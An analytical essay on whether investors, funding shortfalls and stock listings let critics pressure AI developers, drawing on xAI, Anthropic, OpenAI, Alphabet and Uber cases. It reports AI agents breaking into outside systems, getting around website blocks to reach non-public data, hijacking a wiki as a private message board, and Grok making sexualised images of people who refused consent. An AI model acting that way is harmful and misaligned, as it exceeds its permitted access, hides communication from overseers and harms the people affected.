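On 8 July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI had recently told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The company deleted the posts, apologised, and blamed a code change that had been live for 16 hours. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission. xAI still released its next model on 9 July, and within a week the Pentagon had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

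Investors had little opportunity to punish the company. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, records that xAI raised $10 billion that July. But xAI had completed the deal about a week before the posts, and half of the money was debt. When xAI next closed a funding round, the MechaHitler affair was six months old and a worse scandal had begun.

In late December 2025, users of X discovered that Grok would edit photographs of real people, including some children, to show them in little or no clothing. One of the victims was Ashley St. Clair, a political commentator and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children. *Investors are pouring money into Elon Musk’s xAI* (Hinchliffe, 2026) reports that when she told Grok she did not consent, it acknowledged this but went on producing images that were more explicit.

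On 6 January 2026, while the scandal was still growing, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion at a valuation of about $230 billion. It had sought $15 billion, as its law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, confirmed in *S&C Advises xAI in Latest $20 Billion Equity Financing* (2026). Authorities in Europe and India had already begun investigating Grok, according to Çelebi's *xAI raises $20 billion in Series E funding* (2026). The investors included Nvidia, the Qatar Investment Authority and Fidelity, which manages ordinary people's savings.

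The dates again weaken what seems like the clearest case of investors ignoring a scandal. The scandal was about two weeks old when the $20 billion round was announced, and investors take longer than that to negotiate a round of that size. The press had reported on a planned round at the same valuation in November. The announcement shows that any withdrawals weren't enough to stop the deal, but not what investors would have paid if they had started negotiating in mid-January.

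xAI's valuation gives a better reason to think that its investors were insulated. Sacra estimates that xAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025 was about $500 million, excluding X's advertising. X was worth $33 billion when xAI merged with it in March 2025. Subtracting that from xAI's valuation leaves $197 billion, or nearly 400 times revenue, compared with 22 times for Anthropic and 36 for OpenAI on the figures used earlier. Almost none of that price can have depended on xAI's existing customers. Of all the developers, xAI is closest to the company in the valuation model that has little to lose from a boycott.

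Governments had more success than the market at putting pressure on xAI. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on 10 and 11 January. Ofcom, the British media regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general opened another on 14 January. American senators asked Apple and Google to remove the X and Grok apps from their stores, which would have cut xAI off from many of its users.

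xAI's restrictions followed in steps. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which critics called charging for abuse. On 14 January it said it had stopped Grok on X from editing pictures of real people into bikinis and similar clothing, for subscribers as well, and would block such images elsewhere in countries where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within weeks. A company whose investors had just given it $5 billion more than it asked for had backed down in eight days. Public outrage drove this, but it worked through people who could block the product.

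On 2 February, SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued it at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so the price is weak evidence of what an outsider would have paid. European and French authorities continued to investigate, but after the deal any effect on xAI's value could no longer be separated from the performance of SpaceX's rocket business. SpaceX's record IPO in June shows that the scandal did not prevent the company from selling shares, but it doesn't show whether the scandal lowered their price.

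### Anthropic, its investors and the Pentagon

The best evidence of how investors behave during a scandal comes from Anthropic, because several of its investors talked to reporters during the key week of its dispute with the Pentagon. The Pentagon insisted that AI companies accept "all lawful uses" of their models, and Anthropic refused to drop its exceptions for surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

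The contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff* (Mathews, 2026). Investors feared a much larger loss because Hegseth said that every government contractor would have to stop using Anthropic's models in any part of its business, and business customers provided about 80% of Anthropic's revenue.

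Within days, investors told executives that they supported the company but wanted it to find a solution, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), which drew on seven people familiar with the talks. Two venture capital firms, Lightspeed and Iconiq, discussed possible solutions with other shareholders. Some investors contacted people they knew in the Trump administration. Others were irritated that Amodei had antagonised officials instead of courting them, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

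Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, but its chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the company came up in a meeting with Hegseth, according to *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026). However, Anthropic is also the biggest user of Amazon's own AI chips, and a trade group that includes Amazon and Nvidia wrote to the Pentagon expressing concern. Strategic investors have other business to protect on both sides of such a dispute. Their silence is also hard to interpret, because one investor told Albergotti that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing.

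The six smaller shareholders Mathews spoke to disagreed with each other. Jacques Tohme of the investment firm Amerocap did not agree with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds was disappointed to see the dispute aired in public, but expected no real damage from losing "just one contract". Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought that the goodwill would outweigh the lost contracts, and that Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't. They are a small sample of about 270 investors, and people who talk to journalists may not be typical.

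Still, the investors in these accounts talked about losing customers and about the coming IPO, much as shareholders in any software company would. Nobody argued that the dispute was unimportant because AGI would soon make Anthropic's current sales look small. This counts against the simplest version of the claim that bets on AGI shield developers from reputational pressure. Because Anthropic was private, the investors' alarm could not show up in a share price, and an outsider looking only at its funding rounds would have seen no sign of trouble.

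Some investors, fearing a government sanction, wanted Anthropic to be more accommodating to the Pentagon, which campaigners may not like. Much of the press coverage was favourable to Anthropic, and its app became the most popular in Apple's store. So the case shows that investors will press a developer when they expect it to lose business, but it is not an example of investors passing on the public's criticism.

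The investors did not get their way either. Anthropic kept its exceptions and went to court. According to Reuters, some investors had concluded that Amodei could not be seen to give in without alienating a core group of employees and the consumers who had flocked to Anthropic because of his stance. The people whose departure would have hurt the company most quickly favored the stricter limits, as they did at OpenAI the same week.

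The threat shrank when Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March, which covered only the use of its models as a direct part of military contracts, according to Fortune (2026). Microsoft said it could keep working with Anthropic on everything else. The arms maker Lockheed Martin, which would have to stop using Anthropic's models, expected "minimal impacts" on its work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reported that the narrow wording gave customers and investors some reassurance. Anthropic's annualised revenue had meanwhile risen from $14 billion to about $19 billion in a few weeks.

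It is unclear from the May round whether investors still wanted a discount for the risk of further sanctions. In February they valued Anthropic at about 27 times its annualised revenue at the time (380 ÷ 14), and in May at about 21 times its annualised second-quarter revenue. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because second-quarter revenue includes sales made in June, after the round. With whole-quarter revenue for both dates, as in the earlier comparison, the ratio barely changes.

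### Break-ins before an IPO

The legal dispute turned against Anthropic while it was preparing to go public. A federal district court had largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, according to Nolan, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. In September, Anthropic judged that the models had ignored signs that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. That month, a former Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, wrote in a widely shared post that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added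 that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly" (Forlini, 2026, *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic*).

Two months later, Anthropic sold more shares than it had planned, at a higher price than it had first proposed, even though its product had recently broken into strangers' computers and its prospectus warned of catastrophe. This is the strongest evidence for insulation in the record because these investors, unlike the buyers in OpenAI's and xAI's rounds, committed their money after the bad news was public.

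The sale was still smaller than people had once hoped. *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes some of the weak mood to a scandal at Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his personal conduct, including a relationship with someone suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Investors expected closer scrutiny of whether the industry was obeying export laws. Politicians who had campaigned against data centres were also about to take control of Congress. Both threatened the supply of computing power, which matters to anyone betting on AGI.

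Anthropic's share price has so far been too erratic to show how investors react to bad news. On 24 November, its fourth day of trading, the stock fell as low as $75.61 and closed at $81.91 (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). That close was 16% below its first closing price, but the stock then rose by about a third in a week. Just over two weeks of trading is too little data for an event study, and swings this large would hide the effect of a typical boycott.

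### OpenAI's agents

OpenAI's troubles in the second half of 2026 were more serious than anything QuitGPT had complained about. In July, its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In early September, Reuters revealed that other OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki and used it as a message board among themselves. OpenAI confirmed that it had known about this and had not reported it.

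Later that month the *New York Times* reported four more cases, summarised in Hensley's (2026) *OpenAI’s AI Tried to Breach 4 Other Targets*. In all four, the agents were collecting data for ordinary research tasks, not security tests, and when a website blocked them they looked for another way in. Attempts on the University of New Mexico's digital library and on Data USA, a public source of employment figures, apparently failed. Officials said an attempt to reach private information at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare also failed.

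The fourth attempt succeeded on 18 June, when an agent got into the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened some non-public files containing totals of health spending. The authorities found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The Australian government was angry that OpenAI took about three months to notify it, and began a forensic investigation with the help of its signals intelligence agency.

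Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s agents are still ransacking the web*, reported on 29 September that more incidents had followed and OpenAI had paused all research. In October, OpenAI disclosed another four cases involving financial, medical and government data. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reported that OpenAI rated two of them critical and did not discover or disclose those two until months after they happened.

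The pause is the largest concession in this record. In the valuation model, delaying the prize by a month costs the developer about 0.5% of its value, more than the two-year boycott. But OpenAI had reasons other than its reputation to stop its agents. It did not know how to keep them out of other people's computers, and each new break-in exposed it to lawsuits and possibly criminal charges, so it might have stopped them even if it had no critics.

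Investors' views of the incidents mostly have to be inferred. EconoTimes' *Investor Doubts Complicate OpenAI’s $20 Billion Financing Round* (2026) reports that investors now considering OpenAI's unfilled private round have questioned its valuation and how much more capital it will need. The article does not mention the break-ins as an obstacle. That fits the claim that bets on AGI shield developers from reputational pressure, although an investor who expected stricter rules or longer pauses could also express that concern by saying the price was too high.

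Altman, however, did connect safety with selling shares. When he put off OpenAI's IPO in September, he said the company had a lot to do first, including "meeting this moment of what is going to be required for safety and alignment" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Fears of an AI catastrophe were rising at the time (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

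If he meant it, a scandal about safety helped postpone what could have been one of the largest share sales in history, and the delay could hold up Amazon's conditional $35 billion. But safety is a more flattering explanation than weak demand. Anthropic was growing faster and about to sell shares to many of the same investors, which was enough reason to wait even without the scandal.

### Alphabet's two bad days

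Alphabet's investors could react immediately, and twice they reacted sharply. On 6 February 2023, Google published an advertisement in which Bard wrongly credited the James Webb Space Telescope with taking the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Reuters pointed out the mistake two days later, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value that day, while the American market fell by 1.1%. If Alphabet's shares usually move 1.1% for each 1% move in the market, the expected fall was 1.2%, so the abnormal return was about −6.5%, some 14 times the average for a boycott.

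The timing explains much of the fall. Microsoft had presented its new Bing chatbot the day before, and Google's own presentation that day had disappointed. Investors were reacting to a hint that Google was losing the race in AI and that its search business might be at stake, rather than to its error about telescopes.

The dispute over Gemini a year later looks more like a conventional scandal. When users asked for pictures of historical figures, the model produced racially diverse German soldiers of 1943 and American founding fathers, and conservatives accused Google of political bias. Alphabet's shares fell 4.4% on Monday 26 February 2024, when the market fell 0.4%, an abnormal return of about −4%. Google had already stopped Gemini from making images of people the previous Thursday, so the fall in the share price cannot have caused that concession. Google responded to the ridicule itself,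 or to what it expected to follow.

Alphabet's shares recovered from the Gemini fall within a month and from the Bard fall by May 2023. Both falls stood out from the noise of daily trading, which few reactions to boycotts do. But people remember these two cases because the shares fell, and nobody keeps a list of the embarrassing chatbot errors that left Alphabet's price unchanged. A proper event study would start with a complete list of AI incidents and then look up the share prices. It would have to exclude many of the most serious incidents, because they happened at companies that were private at the time.

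### What a boom can hide

AI valuations have risen so steeply since 2023 that even an expensive scandal could go unnoticed. Suppose the Pentagon dispute lowered Anthropic's valuation in May by a tenth, from $1 trillion to the $900 billion at which investors actually valued the company before adding their money. Anthropic then had to sell 6.7% of the company to raise $65 billion (65 ÷ 965), when it would otherwise have sold 6.1% (65 ÷ 1,065). The dispute would have cost its existing owners about 0.6% of the company, worth some $6 billion, or 30 times the value of the Pentagon contract. Yet the valuation in the table would still have more than doubled in three months.

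It is hard to solve this problem by comparing a developer in a scandal with a rival outside it, as researchers did with Tesla and other makers of electric cars, because AI developers compete for the same users, staff and investors. Claude gained some of the customers that ChatGPT lost in March, so Anthropic's success is partly a result of OpenAI's scandal, and comparing the two would exaggerate the damage to OpenAI. By the summer, both companies' models were breaking into other people's systems, so neither company could serve as a scandal-free comparison for the other.

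The table also has only eleven rows, from four companies, whereas King needed hundreds of protests and boycotts to detect a fall of half a percent. The same investors appear repeatedly. Nvidia, for example, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so one change in its view of AI could affect all three valuations at once.

The record also leaves out investors deterred by a scandal and share sales that never happened. If OpenAI had gone ahead with an IPO in the autumn of 2026 and sold its shares cheaply, the table would include a clear case of a scandal followed by a lower price. OpenAI waited, so there is no price to compare. A developer can avoid selling at a bad moment for as long as its cash lasts.

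## Funding shortfalls: whether the need for new money gives critics a lever

OpenAI spends several billion dollars a month more than it takes in, so its cash will eventually run out. Before then it has to persuade investors again, whatever they have read about it since they last invested. A developer that raises money every few months has to take seriously whatever alarms investors, which gives its critics a way to put pressure on it.

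This argument works even if every investor believes in AGI. Someone who is certain that AGI is coming still has to ask whether this particular developer will have the money to build it, and that depends on the other investors. Take the developer from the valuation model, with a present business worth 20 and a prize worth 800. Suppose its chance of winning the prize is 10% if its next funding round fills and 5% if it doesn't. It is then worth 100 in the first case and 60 in the second, so an investor who thinks the round will fill with probability q should value it at

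60 + 40q

If the developer asks for 90, an investor should buy only if q is at least 75%. Suppose a scandal lowers an investor's estimate of q from 80% to 70%. The developer's value to that investor falls from 92 to 88, which is below the price, so the investor drops out. Even an investor who thinks the scandal is nonsense may drop out if they expect others to take it seriously. Each investor who leaves also gives the next one a reason to leave.

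A large strategic investor can prevent a funding shortfall by committing early, as Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank did in February 2026. Critics also have less leverage if the developer has so much cash that one failed round would hardly change its prospects. But a shortfall is a real danger. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI as having been "just a single bear market away from falling behind". In the autumn of 2026, AI shares fell while OpenAI was raising money.

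### OpenAI's unfilled round

In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. In October it lowered the valuation to $1.25 trillion, and by 30 October, the deadline for investors to commit, it had cut its fundraising target to about $20 billion (Dina 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). Some investors had reduced their commitments as AI shares fell. The Nasdaq lost 2.9% on 30 October and stood 7.8% below its record of 6 October. Alphabet's shares had lost 12% the day before, after it published its results.

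OpenAI received about $11 billion from investors on 6 November and hoped to raise up to $9 billion more over the following weeks, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. At the start of December it was still seeking the rest and had given investors more time. A financial adviser told the *Financial Times* that not one wealthy client was interested and that filling the round had taken "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors, Faisal reports. Eight months earlier, individuals had put more than $3 billion into OpenAI through their banks.

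Since releasing ChatGPT in 2022, OpenAI had usually raised more money than it asked for with little trouble, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble*.

OpenAI announced over the summer that it would postpone its IPO until at least 2027, according to Tangermann (2026), in *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall*. In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff not to worry if Anthropic went first, because "we are running our own race". So neither the slow funding round nor Anthropic's listing, to which Kitson attributes the delay, can have caused the original decision. That decision also came before Altman publicly gave safety as a reason for waiting, which makes safety a less convincing explanation, although the July break-in at Hugging Face had already happened.

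### What the investors objected to

The most common complaints were about price and spending. OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, on revenue of $10 billion. Anthropic lost $567 million on revenue of $17 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) quotes an investor in both companies as saying that their valuations "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". At Anthropic's IPO price, OpenAI's valuation was 17% below Anthropic's (1 − 1.25 ÷ 1.5).

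The comparison is slightly unfair to OpenAI. Anthropic's revenue includes sales made through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some partner sales (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Anthropic's shares have risen since the IPO, passing $110 on 1 December. That price values Anthropic at about $2 trillion, so OpenAI's asking price is now more than a third lower. If the comparison with Anthropic was the main obstacle, the rest of the round should now be easier to sell.

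Some investors also expected to be able to buy shares for less later. Two of them told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to go public at less than $1.25 trillion unless the mood about AI improved. Anyone who agrees has a reason to refuse the private round, because the same shares may cost less in six months.

The closest thing to a complaint about conduct was distrust of OpenAI's figures. Landymore reports that in September the company told investors its annualised revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. Kitson adds that critics doubted the company's non-binding spending commitments, and that some backers were annoyed when OpenAI presented the lower valuation as a benefit to them. All this made OpenAI look unreliable to people who read its accounts, but it has little to do with what a campaign group would publicise.

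None of the investors quoted in these accounts mentioned the Pentagon contract, the risk of catastrophe, or the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, four of which the *New York Times* had reported in the month the round began. Nearly all the accounts go back to a few newspaper reports with anonymous sources, and investors negotiating a price have a reason to talk about price. The adviser whose clients were uninterested did not say why. Still, if safety scandals had been a serious obstacle, someone would probably have mentioned them.

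Public hostility to AI may also have affected the round indirectly. Landymore attributes the fall in AI shares partly to fear of a regulatory crackdown after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Pejic lists the political backlash and higher interest rates among the reasons the market had become less welcoming to AI companies. The election was on 3 November, so the result cannot explain why investors cut their commitments in October, though the polls might. The result could help explain why the last $9 billion has been so hard to find. But fear of regulation lowers the price of every AI company, including those that have behaved well, so it gives OpenAI little reason to change its conduct.

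### What a shortfall costs

OpenAI's operating loss does not show how urgently it needs money, because an operating loss is different from cash spent. $20 billion would cover about four and a half months of losses at $13.5 billion a quarter, but those losses include $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. An operating loss can also leave out cash paid in advance for equipment. OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in during 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Only $3.7 billion of the 2026 total fell in the first quarter.

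| Measure of OpenAI's need for cash | Per month | How long $20 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Operating loss, third quarter of 2026 | $4.5 billion | 4.4 months |
| The same loss without pay in shares | $3.6 billion | 5.5 months |
| Net cash spent, April to December 2026 (forecast) | $4.6 billion | 4.4 months |
| Net cash spent, 2027 (forecast) | $3.3 billion | 6 months |

OpenAI is further from running out of cash than these figures suggest. It had more than $100 billion at the end of September, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元*, another Chinese summary of The Information's reporting. If it spends a net $15 billion in the last quarter of 2026 and receives only the $11 billion that investors have already wired, it would start 2027 with about $96 billion and end the year with $56 billion. In July it told investors that it would spend a net $278 billion from 2026 to 2030.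 Subtracting the latest forecasts for the first two years leaves about $64 billion a year for the other three. At that rate, the cash would last until late 2028. If spending in 2027 exceeds the forecast by as much as it did in 2026, the cash would run out in the first half of 2028.

The $9 billion shortfall does not threaten OpenAI's survival, so its managers can wait for investors to become more receptive. But they cannot wait until the money runs out, because suppliers and staff would become nervous long before then. The pressure to raise money should grow during 2027, when the company also plans to go public.

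A lower valuation would cost OpenAI's existing owners little. The $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new money, so investors who put in $20 billion would get 1.575% of the company (20 ÷ 1,270). If bad press lowered the valuation by a tenth, to $1.125 trillion, they would get 1.747% (20 ÷ 1,145). The existing owners would give up an extra 0.17 percentage points, worth about $2 billion. The cut from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion had about the same effect. OpenAI has so far raised $11 billion of the $30 billion it sought. The $19 billion shortfall would have paid for more than four months of spending.

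Bad press therefore matters a great deal if it makes a round fail, but hardly at all if it only lowers the valuation. A company can usually fill a round by accepting a lower valuation. If OpenAI could fill its round tomorrow at $1 trillion, it would have to give up 1.96% of the company, about 0.39 percentage points more than at $1.25 trillion. That would be well worth it if OpenAI badly needed the last $9 billion. Instead, it gave investors more time, which suggests that it would rather protect its valuation. It can do so because it has cash in the bank.

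The calculation leaves out some of OpenAI's reasons to protect its share price. OpenAI pays staff partly in shares, so a lower valuation cuts the value of what they already own and makes it easier for a rival to hire them. Buyers in an IPO would also treat the last private price as a guide. A down round is a sale of shares at a lower price than the previous one. Pejic argues that OpenAI is in a "down-round trap" because going public well below its private valuation would raise comparatively little cash and undermine its story about its future. Even at a valuation of $1.125 trillion, though, investors who bought at $852 billion in March would be about a third better off.

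A low share price also costs existing owners more when the company has to raise more money. If OpenAI needed $150 billion, the same 10% fall in valuation would cost its owners about one percentage point of ownership, or $13 billion. A campaign that damages a developer's reputation for years could therefore cost it far more than one that coincides with a single funding round.

### Lenders and insurers

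Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading independent developers, depend more on outside funding than their current losses suggest because of their future spending commitments. Anthropic's prospectus disclosed about $895 billion in such commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's computing commitments come to about $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026).

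Anthropic, by contrast, took in $2.6 billion more cash than it spent in the third quarter, so for now it could cover its spending without new investors. Its commitments become a problem only if its growth slows. A developer that runs short of money can also try to renegotiate with its suppliers, especially if the commitment was never binding or the supplier is a shareholder.

Both companies plan to borrow, and lenders have much less reason than shareholders to ignore bad news. A lender who is owed $1 billion gets at most $1 billion plus interest, even if the borrower builds AGI. A scandal might convince shareholders that the developer's models are powerful, but that wouldn't increase what the lender is owed. Suppose a lender could earn 5% safely elsewhere and would recover 40% of the money if the developer went bust. If the chance of that is 3% a year, the lender has to charge about 7.0%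 to match the safe return on average. If a scandal raises the chance to 6%, the rate rises to about 9.1%. On $100 billion of debt, that increase would cost the developer about $2.1 billion a year.

No major agency has given OpenAI a credit rating, a grade of how likely a borrower is to repay, and this makes borrowing expensive. To get a good rating, it would have to satisfy analysts who look for lawsuits, unstable management and trouble with regulators. These analysts might be more attentive than venture capitalists to campaigners with solid evidence of a future liability, but they would be no more interested in a protest with no financial consequences.

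Much of the borrowing for AI is also indirect. A data-centre company borrows against a developer's promise to rent the building, so its lenders have to judge whether the developer will still be paying rent in ten years. If they come to doubt it, the developer may find that nobody will build for it on acceptable terms, even though it never sought a loan itself.

Insurers could apply some of the same pressure as campaigners, because they often require customers to take precautions before covering them. A fire insurer may insist on sprinklers, and an insurer of AI developers could insist on outside audits. So far, insurers have mostly tried to avoid the risk. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. The press reported that year that OpenAI had no more than $300 million of cover for AI risks, while Anthropic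 agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright case brought by authors.

An insurer that refuses to cover a developer can't require an audit as a condition of coverage. But its refusal gives shareholders a selfish reason to care about safety, and it may worry businesses that use AI models. A bank whose own insurer excludes AI mistakes could ask the developer to promise compensation for them, or could buy less from the developer.

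### Which way investors push

A developer that depends on investors has to listen to them, but investors and campaigners may want quite different things. The best example of investors acting on a scandal is Uber in 2017.

In January 2017, people accused Uber of undermining a taxi drivers' strike against President Trump's travel ban, and more than 200,000 customers deleted their accounts. In February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, described how managers had ignored her complaints of sexual harassment. Within weeks, Google's driverless-car company, Waymo, sued Uber over stolen trade secrets, and the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had used a secret program to avoid inspectors. On 20 June five large investors demanded that the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, resign at once. They held more than a quarter of the shares and about 40% of the votes. Kalanick and his allies could probably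 have outvoted them, but he resigned that day.

Like today's AI developers, Uber was private, was losing a lot of money, and had investors who hoped for an enormous future business, in its case driverless cars. Those investors still acted on the company's scandals because they expected them to be expensive. Uber was losing American customers to its rival Lyft, faced the Waymo lawsuit, and could not easily go public in that condition. Early in 2018, SoftBank bought a large block of existing shares at a price that valued Uber at about $48 billion, some 30% less than before the scandals.

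The investors' power over Kalanick came from their votes, their board seat and their ability to make his position miserable, not from Uber's need for cash. Uber had about $7 billion and was losing roughly $700 million a quarter, so it could have kept going for about two and a half years without new money. Investors in AI developers usually have less formal power. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation appoints its board, and Anthropic's trust elects most of its directors, so an investor who wanted to remove either chief executive would have to persuade people who don't answer to investors.

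OpenAI's investors pushed in the opposite direction in November 2023, after the nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Investors in the company's profit-making arm had no vote. Microsoft, which had promised about $13 billion, learned of the decision only minutes before the public did. But the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and the deal was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Other investors looked into suing the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave.

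Helen Toner, one of the directors who left when Altman returned, later said that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety procedures. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board concluded that a breakdown of trust had caused it, not concerns about safety. Whoever is right, investors supported Altman against the only people at OpenAI with the formal power to remove him. The staff probably mattered more than the investors, but the share purchase gave both groups the same interest.

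The two cases are consistent if investors back whoever they think will protect their money. Kalanick had become a threat to Uber's value, while OpenAI stood to lose value without Altman. Campaigners who want investors to restrain a chief executive therefore have to show that keeping that person, or continuing a particular practice, would cost investors more than a change would. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, several investors thought that keeping the company's limits on military use would cost them more than changing them.

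SoftBank used its money to push OpenAI still more directly. In March 2025 it agreed to lead a $40 billion round, with most of the money to follow at the end of the year. If OpenAI had not restructured by then, the total would fall to $20 billion. Half the money therefore depended on a change that many critics opposed, because OpenAI's original plan would have taken control away from the nonprofit. The deal gives campaigners strong evidence that investors can make a developer act. Investors could also make funding conditional on an outside audit, but the reports on the 2026 round mention no investor who has.

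The deadline also helped some of OpenAI's critics, though SoftBank probably didn't intend that. OpenAI could not safely restructure without the agreement of the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Former employees, charities and prominent scientists had urged both officials to protect the nonprofit's role. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The final agreement in October also kept a safety committee with the power to stop the release of a model. With $20 billion at stake, OpenAI had a strong reason to settle before the end of the year, which strengthened the officials' bargaining position. In this case the need for money gave critics leverage, but they used it through officials who could block the deal, while SoftBank pushed in the opposite direction.

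### When critics could use the lever

A funding shortfall helps critics most when the developer cannot wait for the money, and OpenAI currently can. A campaign that delayed its current round by three months would embarrass the company, but the same delay in 2028 could be disastrous if it had spent its reserves by then. Campaigners can track a listed company's cash and losses through its quarterly reports, but for a private company they depend on leaks, such as the report of OpenAI's $100 billion. Criticism matters more in the weeks before a deadline for commitments than in the weeks after it, when investors have already signed.

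Critics' leverage also depends on investors having somewhere else to put their money. Until 2026, few people could buy shares in any of the leading independent developers, so those who wanted to bet on AGI had to take what was on offer. Now anyone can buy shares in Anthropic. Pejic asks why any investor would choose OpenAI over Anthropic without a heavy discount, and a fairly small worry can decide the matter for an investor who compares them this way. If two developers seem equally likely to build AGI, even an investor who is certain AGI is coming has no reason to pick the one with more scandals. Reputation therefore matters more to the choice between developers than a bet on AGI as a whole would suggest.

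Investors also have to expect the harm to cost them money. Uber's scandals led to lawsuits and drove customers away. A break-in by an AI agent could lead to claims for damages or a ban on some uses of the product, so campaigners would do better to document those consequences than to repeat that the company is reckless. The risk of human extinction is less useful to critics, because investors can't avoid it by moving their money to another company.

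Investors can now easily switch from OpenAI to a rival, but OpenAI has plenty of cash, and its investors do not seem to expect its safety failures to cost them much. Anthropic has even less immediate need for money. Google, Meta and SpaceX can draw on their other businesses. A smaller developer that is still private and has only a year of cash might be the most exposed to pressure over funding, but it is also less likely to build the most dangerous models.

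### Where the money goes instead

Suppose a campaign stops OpenAI from raising its last $9 billion. The investors who refused still have the money, and many of them still want to bet on AGI. If they use it to buy new Anthropic shares, Anthropic can buy the computing power that OpenAI could not. The total spent on building AGI is then the same as if the campaign had failed.

Money that investors move from OpenAI to Anthropic helps Anthropic less directly now that it is listed, because people who buy its shares on the stock exchange pay other shareholders. The extra demand still raises the share price, which lets Anthropic sell new shares or pay staff on better terms later. OpenAI would lose $9 billion at once, while Anthropic would gain a smaller advantage over several years. Withholding money from one developer could therefore slow the industry a little for a time.

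A shift in funding that changes which developer leads does almost nothing for campaigners who want every developer to stop training larger models. It could help those who want developers to accept outside audits a lot, because a developer that sees money going to a more careful rival has a reason to become more careful itself. That incentive exists only if investors are rewarding care. In the autumn of 2026 they seem to have preferred Anthropic for its revenue and smaller losses, and its own models had also broken into outside systems that summer.

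A funding shortfall can also change which investors a developer depends on. As others cut their commitments to OpenAI's round, investors from the United Arab Emirates became its likely largest backers, and the deal would give the company an option to lease computing capacity in the region. A state-backed fund in Abu Dhabi has less to fear from American newspapers, voters or pension savers than most of the investors it would replace. If bad press drives away the investors who care about it, the developer's owners will, as a group, be less sensitive to criticism.

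A developer that is short of money may also become less careful. Safety research brings in no revenue in the next quarter, and outside testing can delay products that would. OpenAI has already responded to its losses with price cuts and a push into AI agents, the same kind of product that broke into other people's systems. Campaigners who frighten its investors could lead managers to sell more agents sooner, unless the investors make safer conduct a condition of funding.

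## Stock-market listing: exclusions, shareholder votes and founder control

Axios wrote in April 2026 that AI companies might regret ignoring public opinion once they had public shareholders. Anthropic and SpaceX now have public shareholders, but the founders of both companies kept voting control.

### What a listing exposes

Anthropic's seven co-founders each own about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). At the IPO price, each founder's shares are worth about $20 billion. If a boycott lowered the share price by half a percent, about the average drop in King's boycott study, each founder would lose about $100 million. That loss may not change a founder's mind, because each would still have about $19.9 billion and has pledged to give 80% of it away.

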